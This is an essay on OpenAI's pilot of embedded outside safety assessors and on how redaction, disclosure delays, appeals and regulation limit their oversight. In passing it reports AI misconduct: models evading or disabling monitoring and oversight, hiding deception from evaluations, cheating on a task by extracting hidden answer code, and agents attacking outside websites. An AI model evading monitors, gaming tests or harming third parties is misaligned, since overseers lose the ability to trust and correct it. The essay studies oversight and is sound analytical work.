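Apollo plans two reports, the first on training incentives and the second on evaluations, internal use and whether subversive reasoning would be detectable. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. If OpenAI does confine the work to one part of one model's training, as Apollo's head of research complained in December, that list could take up much of the second report.

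METR generally keeps the right to flag redactions, as it did at Anthropic, and would probably not accept less from OpenAI.

Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns along the way, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. This suits a team helping to debug training runs, because engineers need to hear about faults quickly. But the public won't know what Goodfire found but didn't publish, and posts about successful methods could give a more favorable picture than the full results would.

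### Whether OpenAI has a veto

Medical research has a well-known example of a real veto. In the late 1980s the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions. She found that the cheaper versions worked just as well. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. In January 1995, under threat of legal action, she withdrew her paper shortly before the *Journal of the American Medical Association* was due to print it, and it did not appear until more than two years later.

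OpenAI cannot veto Apollo's conclusions, or Transluce's conclusions about models that the public can use, so the claim that it has a general veto is wrong. For example, if Transluce decides that an evaluation of a released model misses most deception, it can publish that judgment even if OpenAI dislikes it.

The criticism is close to right for results about internal-only models, which Transluce may collect but not publish. Suppose an OpenAI evaluation detects deception in the released models but misses it in an internal one, perhaps because the newer model is better at hiding it. Transluce could publish the reassuring result but not the worrying one, though it could give both to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can tell readers how redactions and refused requests for access affected its conclusions, but its published terms don't say whether it can also explain the effect of this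 ban. It is therefore unclear whether Transluce could even hint at the worrying result.

OpenAI has a fair reason to keep quiet about unreleased models, since competitors could learn from test scores what it is about to launch. That reason applies much less to a statement that an evaluation failed to detect deception, which reveals little about the model's capabilities. OpenAI could let Transluce describe such failures without naming the model and still protect its product plans. The ban might also lapse for a model released before the report came out, but OpenAI decides when to release its models.

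OpenAI can also keep an employee's account out of Apollo's reports by declining to attest to it, unless Apollo can establish the same fact independently.

### A conclusion that readers can't check

Redaction can badly damage a report even if it leaves the conclusions unchanged. Suppose Apollo's first report contains the invented passages below, and OpenAI asks Apollo to remove confidential details about training.

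| Part of the report | Draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Training gave the model a small incentive to evade monitoring, and OpenAI's fix removed most of it. | The same |
| Evidence | The grader rewarded the model after it had switched off a logging tool in 312 of 4,000 sampled attempts (7.8%). After the fix, it did so in 16 of 4,000 (0.4%). | The grader sometimes rewarded the model after it had evaded monitoring. After the fix, it did so less often. |
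| Method | Both samples came from coding tasks, although the model also trained on research and office tasks. | Both samples came from the training run. |
| Note on redactions | None | OpenAI redacted rates and task descriptions, and the conclusion depends significantly on them. |

Every sentence in the published version is true, and OpenAI hasn't removed anything simply because it was unfavourable. The rates and the mix of tasks are real commercial information, since a rival would learn something from them about how OpenAI trains its models.

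But a reader of the draft could have disagreed with Apollo that rewarding evasion in nearly 8% of attempts is "small", given how many attempts a large training run contains. She might also have noticed that Apollo tested the fix only on coding tasks, and asked whether the grader still rewarded evasion in other tasks. A reader of the published version can't raise either objection, because she learns from the note only that something important is missing, not whether it would make her more or less worried.

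OpenAI could reduce this loss without giving up much. Apollo could give a range, such as "between 5% and 10%", which would help a competitor very little. It could also say that the samples left out some kinds of task without saying which. Where even that would reveal too much, a second outside expert could read the full draft and state publicly whether she reached the same conclusion. Readers would still have to rely on other people's judgment, but not on that of one organisation alone.

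### Time to fix a problem

A report can also come out complete but late. In its September principles, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and its November protocols provide for what OpenAI calls "responsible disclosure periods".

The term comes from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and waits before publishing, so that criminals don't learn about the flaw before it is fixed. Google's Project Zero, which looks for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The deadline matters as much as the delay, because the maker knows the details will come out whether or not it has fixed the flaw.

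Delaying publication works well for some of what the assessors might find. If METR discovered a phrase that made OpenAI's monitors ignore an agent's actions, publishing it at once would help anyone who wanted to misuse the agent, and perhaps a model that later read the report. A delay makes less sense for a finding that a team skipped a test or that a grader rewarded deception. Nobody outside could exploit that knowledge, and retraining a model could take much longer than patching a program.

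AI companies also replace their models quickly. Apollo's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, and by September Apollo was testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. A 90-day delay would have been longer than that gap, and readers would have learned about a problem in one model when many users had moved to the next. OpenAI could then say, perhaps accurately, that the report described an old system.

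Some findings also concern people who can't protect themselves until they are told. During the summer's attack, Hugging Face needed to know that OpenAI's agents were on its servers, and a warning delayed until OpenAI had repaired its sandbox would not have helped. Project Zero's seven-day rule deals with a similar situation. An agreement with OpenAI could let an assessor warn a third party immediately if a model was already harming it.

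Project Zero's more recent practice is also worth adopting. Since 2025, within a week of reporting a flaw, it has announced which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but withheld the technical details. An AI assessor could announce that it had given OpenAI a serious finding about monitoring and would publish it by a certain date. OpenAI would still have time to fix the problem, but couldn't put it off unnoticed.

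### What OpenAI required of earlier testers

OpenAI used to ask for much more control over what outside testers published. In its 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI wrote that it reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its sample contracts required written approval, a term very similar to the one that stopped Betty Dong from publishing.

An accuracy check can catch mistakes before publication, but a company that must approve a report as accurate can also hold it up over an interpretation it considers unfair, such as whether a model "deceived" a user or was merely confused. The grounds for redaction that Transluce and Apollo describe concern confidentiality. Presumably OpenAI can still point out errors, and the assessors can decide whether it is right.

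The terms of the sample contracts were also confidential, so a tester who had signed one couldn't freely tell readers what restrictions it was working under. If OpenAI had refused to approve a report, the public might not have learned that the report existed. By contrast, Transluce has published its main terms, and Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. This may be the most valuable change, since critics have been able to criticize the pilot in such detail largely because the assessors could describe it.

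OpenAI didn't always insist on that secrecy. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval. OpenAI approved the post even though it reported that METR had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR also warned that the cheating made its usual measurement of the model's abilities hard to interpret.

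OpenAI had allowed unwelcome results to be published before. It lists Apollo's report on o1, a 2024 model that sometimes tried to disable its oversight in tests, among the work published after OpenAI's review. These cases show that a company with the power to block a report may choose not to, but they can't show how often it did block one, because a blocked report leaves little trace, especially if the tester can't discuss its contract.

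The rules on unreleased models have changed least. Under the sample contracts, testers had to keep confidential anything they discovered by using such a model, unless OpenAI permitted disclosure or had released the model by the proposed publication date. In one excerpt, this duty expired after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people would still be using the model. Transluce works under much the same restriction, although its pilot is meant to examine models before their public release.

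### What METR published about Anthropic

METR has the longest record of publishing what AI companies show it in private, and some of its results were unwelcome to those companies. In May METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the dangers of automating AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from people about their own productivity. Anthropic still gave METR wider access afterwards.

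In the same month METR launched its first Frontier Risk Report, a pilot that covered four companies. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the pilot, lists them as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the risk that people could lose control of the companies' models. It had technical access to the models and read non-public information about their capabilities, alignment and control measures. It also prepared a private report for each company, so a company could receive more detailed criticism than it would want a rival to read.

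Assessing several companies together could also discourage heavy redaction, because a company that asked to remove far more than the others would stand out. METR kept using the material afterwards, and a month later OpenAI gave METR updated answers to the report's questionnaire for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.

The assessment that METR published on 5 November is more like OpenAI's pilot, because METR studied one company's internal records over a long period. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*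 (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

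The uncertainty around "twice" is large. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of about 1.9. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the factor to 1.4. The team wrote that it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. To settle on two, it relied partly on evidence that Anthropic then redacted. The redactions therefore matter more than they would for a clear-cut result, because readers can't see what persuaded METR to prefer the middle of such a wide range.

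METR also found it hard to describe some redactions without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect. This makes the right to explain a redaction, which Apollo also has, weaker in practice. Brinsa reports METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy on scaling up models, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended Anthropic's reason for them, which was that the details could help competitors develop AI faster. This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, since an AI safety group is unlikely to want to publish information that speeds up AI development. Readers still can't tell from it whether Anthropic needed to remove so much.

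The main finding wasn't especially unwelcome to Anthropic, since Amodei had argued in September that AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and METR largely agreed. A smaller finding is better evidence that METR could embarrass its host. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR had read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

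Anthropic could have redacted the 1.97 figure as non-public information. Because it didn't, the public learned that the company had described its position slightly more reassuringly than its private figures justified. An outsider couldn't have discovered this with any test of a finished model.

OpenAI allowed something comparable in August, when METR and Redwood Research published their account of the Hugging Face attack. But the attack was already public, and trying to suppress an investigation of it would have made OpenAI look much worse. The pilot will be a harder test, because the assessors may find problems that nobody outside OpenAI has heard of.

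No report from the programme seems to have appeared by 5 December. Transluce was just beginning its six weeks then, so it will probably finish in mid-January and then wait for OpenAI's review. Apollo's four months should last until about March, although its report on training incentives could come out before the team leaves.

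## What happens when OpenAI refuses a request

An assessor who wants another file or model has to ask OpenAI for it. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can appeal, but its published procedure only provides for appeals to the company and the foundation that oversees it.

### Who hears a disagreement

Transluce first takes disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions to its point of contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, it can raise its concerns with the Committee directly. GovAI gives the Committee as an example of the oversight body that should hear serious concerns. Transluce's procedure therefore meets GovAI's standard fairly well, although the procedure doesn't mention the government.

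The Committee, which Transluce calls independent, does have some independence from OpenAI's managers. Altman was a member when OpenAI set it up in May 2024, but he left that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The agreements let the Committee require safety measures or stop a model's release, and they keep its chair off the company's own board. With these powers, the Committee ought to be able to get an assessor an incident log.

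It is less independent of OpenAI as a whole. At the time of the restructuring, almost all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, and the Foundation owned about a quarter of the company. A damaging report could therefore cost the Foundation a lot of money.

Not For Private Gain sees early warning signs that the nonprofit isn't exercising enough oversight. The group has long criticised the restructuring, so it could be expected to see such signs quickly. But it also says that the attorneys general secured commitments about just the kind of decision OpenAI faced this summer, such as how soon to resume training and evaluating models after a partial fix. If OpenAI refused an assessor's request for records of how the Committee had handled that decision, the Committee would be hearing an appeal about its own conduct.

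Such an appeal could sensibly go to the two attorneys general, because OpenAI has already made safety commitments to them. Transluce's agreement would have to let it show them confidential material.

### What Transluce's terms leave unstated

Transluce's published terms set no deadline for answering a request. They specify that OpenAI decides on requests for more access, but not whether the Committee can overrule an executive who refuses access or can only give advice.

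Deadlines matter in an assessment that lasts only six weeks, or at most 30 working days. Suppose Transluce asks for transcripts at the end of its second week, and the contact, the executives and the Committee each take five working days to consider the request. Even if Transluce gets the transcripts, it will have only one week left to read them. The terms include no commitment to extend the visit to make up for the delay.

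OpenAI could solve most of this by agreeing to answer requests within a set time, such as three working days, and treating silence as a refusal. Transluce has already promised to report what OpenAI approved and declined, and it could also report how long each answer took.

The terms also don't cover withdrawal. Transluce's staff could stop working, but it is unclear whether Transluce could then publish its findings up to that point, or explain its reasons if they involved confidential information. The terms also don't specify whether OpenAI could end the pilot early.

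Apollo Research is in a somewhat better position. It calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to this right as an essential part of the pilot. If the right continues after the work stops, Apollo could presumably leave and tell the public that it had too little access to reach a conclusion.

### How much pressure an assessor can apply

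OpenAI has most of the bargaining power because it can manage without any particular assessor. In its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models, OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible", as GovAI notes, and OpenAI largely decides what is feasible. An assessor that leaves loses its access to the unreleased models and can't get it anywhere else.

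An assessor can still embarrass OpenAI by complaining publicly, as Apollo's Alex Meinke did about the pilot's scope. Faisal reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had mischaracterised "the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also said the company was disappointed that Apollo had tried to sway its decision before the two sides had finished talking.

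Chen's use of the word "initial" in his reply suggests that Apollo may get more access later, which would be good news. He also objected to Apollo trying to influence the decision, but an assessor that disagrees with its scope ought to do that. His complaint is fairer if he meant that Apollo should have finished the private talks before going public. Meinke may have thought that the talks weren't making progress, or that a public complaint would work faster, though it is too early to know whether it did.

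Resigning would put more pressure on OpenAI, but an assessor can only do it once. In October 2024 the accounting firm Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. The firm said it was unwilling to be associated with the accounts management had prepared, and Super Micro's shares fell by about a third in a day. A review for the company's board later found no evidence of misconduct, so a public resignation can also hurt a company that has done nothing wrong.

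The resignation was so damaging partly because Super Micro needed audited accounts to stay on the stock exchange. Leaving a voluntary body usually has much less effect. Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in 2020 because it didn't think the body had changed how its member companies behaved. The Partnership and the companies carried on without it. An assessor that left OpenAI's pilot would probably get more attention than Access Now did, but OpenAI could still release its next model on time.

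Assessors would have more bargaining power if several of them refused to work below the same minimum terms. OpenAI could replace one assessor quite easily, but it would struggle to replace METR, Apollo and Transluce together because few organisations can do this work. Assessors may also get more choice of whom to work with. GovAI says that xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have signalled general support for embedded assessments. If those companies offered better terms, an assessor could turn OpenAI down without giving up this kind of work.

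### Whether to accept imperfect terms

The main argument for accepting OpenAI's terms is that access tends to grow with experience. METR's access at Anthropic grew this way, and METR might never have gained as much if it had insisted on broad access at the start. A company may find that outsiders keep its secrets and ask useful questions. The assessors learn which records exist, so they can make more precise requests next time. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that the company would share what it learns to help establish best practices across the industry.

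Critics worry that a weak assessment may be worse than none if it persuades people that somebody is checking. Faisal writes that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. The company has argued that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting outside organisations such as Apollo. When Axios asked Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, about Apollo's complaint, she said the company had "walked the walk" on safety. So Apollo's presence at OpenAI could help the company argue against a law that would give evaluators like Apollo more access.

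But outside assessments can also strengthen the case for regulation. METR's November report on Anthropic was heavily redacted, yet according to NPR it led some people in the field to call for new rules against companies using AI to build ever more powerful models on its own. The report had this effect because METR published an alarming conclusion and Anthropic let it stand.

Accepting limited access therefore seems reasonable if the assessor can describe the limits as publicly as OpenAI describes the programme. Transluce and Apollo have done this so far. Transluce said in its first announcement, where a journalist would see it, that its access isn't employee-like.

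The harder problem for an assessor is knowing when to stop. Apollo Research wrote in September that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings "carry little weight in actual decisions about frontier development". Before agreeing to a second round, an assessor could set a condition, for instance that OpenAI has acted on a serious finding or publicly explained why it hasn't. Without such a condition, an assessor can always argue for one more round in the hope that access improves.

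### The White House Accord and its deadlines

OpenAI also made commitments to the American government when its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. One of the four commitments, as Koch and his co-authors describe it, is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

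Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

It isn't settled whether OpenAI's four assessors count as auditors. Under the wording that Koch and Anthropic give, an evaluator is enough, so METR, Apollo and Transluce would probably qualify. Goodfire is a weaker case because it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers. But the December deadline is for auditors, who normally check a whole set of controls against someone else's standard, and none of the four has that job.

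The deadlines are also in an odd order, since an auditor hired on 31 December would have to wait another month for minimum standards to check OpenAI's controls against. The White House may accept the pilot anyway, at least for now, because it meets the looser wording and OpenAI already presents it as fulfilling the Accord.

Even if the assessors count, the Accord may not give them more access. No court can enforce a moral obligation, and a company could hire an auditor by the deadline and still refuse to show it most of its files. The Accord does add some political pressure, because AI companies want the administration's goodwill and would not want to miss a deadline it has announced. This gives the assessors a little more leverage than usual for the rest of December, because OpenAI would find it awkward to lose an assessor just before the deadline.

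Koch and his co-authors think voluntary commitments can't work, because a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Their best evidence is what happened after the Hugging Face attack. The public later learned that OpenAI's agents had also attacked a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and several US government websites. OpenAI said nothing for weeks about at least one of these attacks, which became public only because outside investigators discovered it. OpenAI also refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when they asked. Altman said the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked."

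This record shows that OpenAI's voluntary disclosure has been unreliable, and that even a member of Congress can't count on an answer without the power to compel one. Voluntary assessments may still be useful, because an embedded assessor might have learned of those incidents sooner than Congress did.

### What legal rules would add

Illinois' SB 315 requires large AI developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", as quoted by GovAI. The developer still picks the auditor but can't go without one, which would give an auditor's threat to resign some of the force it had at Super Micro. The audit covers compliance with the law, which requires the company to publish a framework explaining how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company might therefore pass its audit with a framework that commits it to little.

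Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks. They can skip this testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Companies choose the evaluators themselves, and they can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did.

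The EU's AI Act is stronger than the Code because it lets the European Commission demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and request access to the model and its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a company that refuses. The article on evaluations doesn't give the experts a right to work in the company's offices or question its engineers, so it would help Transluce get access to models more than to staff.

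In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government block dangerous models, and make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Congress hasn't passed it, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If it became law in January 2027, government evaluators might not arrive until mid-2028, more than a year after Apollo is due to leave OpenAI.

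The table shows how these arrangements differ, with American nuclear plants for comparison.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the outsider? | What can follow a refusal of access? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pilot | OpenAI | An appeal to the Committee and a public statement by the assessor | Under way |
| White House Accord | The company | Political pressure | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December |
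| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The auditor may resign, and the company must then find another | GovAI counts it as a regulatory requirement |
| EU Code of Practice | The company | Scrutiny by the Commission, which enforces the AI Act | Voluntary, and OpenAI has signed |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, for its own evaluations | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can enforce it |
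| SAFE AI Act | The government | The government could block a model it considers dangerous | Discussion draft |
| US nuclear plants | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Fines, or an order to shut the plant | In force |

OpenAI's objection to the SAFE AI Act, that the government lacks expertise, is a serious one. Few officials could search a training run for signs of deception, and AI companies can pay people who can far more than a government can. But a government could appoint METR or Apollo to work on its behalf instead of employing all the experts itself, as the European Commission may do with outside experts. The same people might then work in the same offices at OpenAI, but the company could no longer decide by itself whether they came back.

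### Inspectors whom a nuclear plant can't refuse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. It began doing so in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The inspectors work at the plant every day, but the agency employs them and moves them to another site after some years so that they don't grow too close to the plant staff.

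The federal regulation that GovAI cites for nuclear sites requires the plant to give these inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". This is nearly what Altman promised in September. The inspectors must still identify themselves and follow the plant's security and radiation rules. The plant must give them a free office, and its employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way unless the inspector asks them to.

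The agency recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. Those companies can't choose a cheaper or friendlier inspector, so paying the fees gives them much less influence than a client has over an auditor. AI companies could likewise pay for embedded assessments without choosing who carries them out.

The system has failed at least once, which should worry advocates of embedded assessment. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The agency had resident inspectors at the plant, and Congress's watchdog, the General Accounting Office, later found that inspectors had known about signs of leaks and corrosion but hadn't recognised how serious they were. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake with the agents'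 message board.

The agency had also let the plant delay a safety inspection by several weeks. Its own inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. So a government can also be too lenient with a company, particularly if it wants the industry to succeed, and an American government that sees AI as a race with China might be lenient for the same reason.

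Even so, the plant's owner could not send the inspectors away, and the failure led to changes in how the agency oversees reactors. If Transluce missed something similar at OpenAI this winter, it would need the company's agreement to look again.
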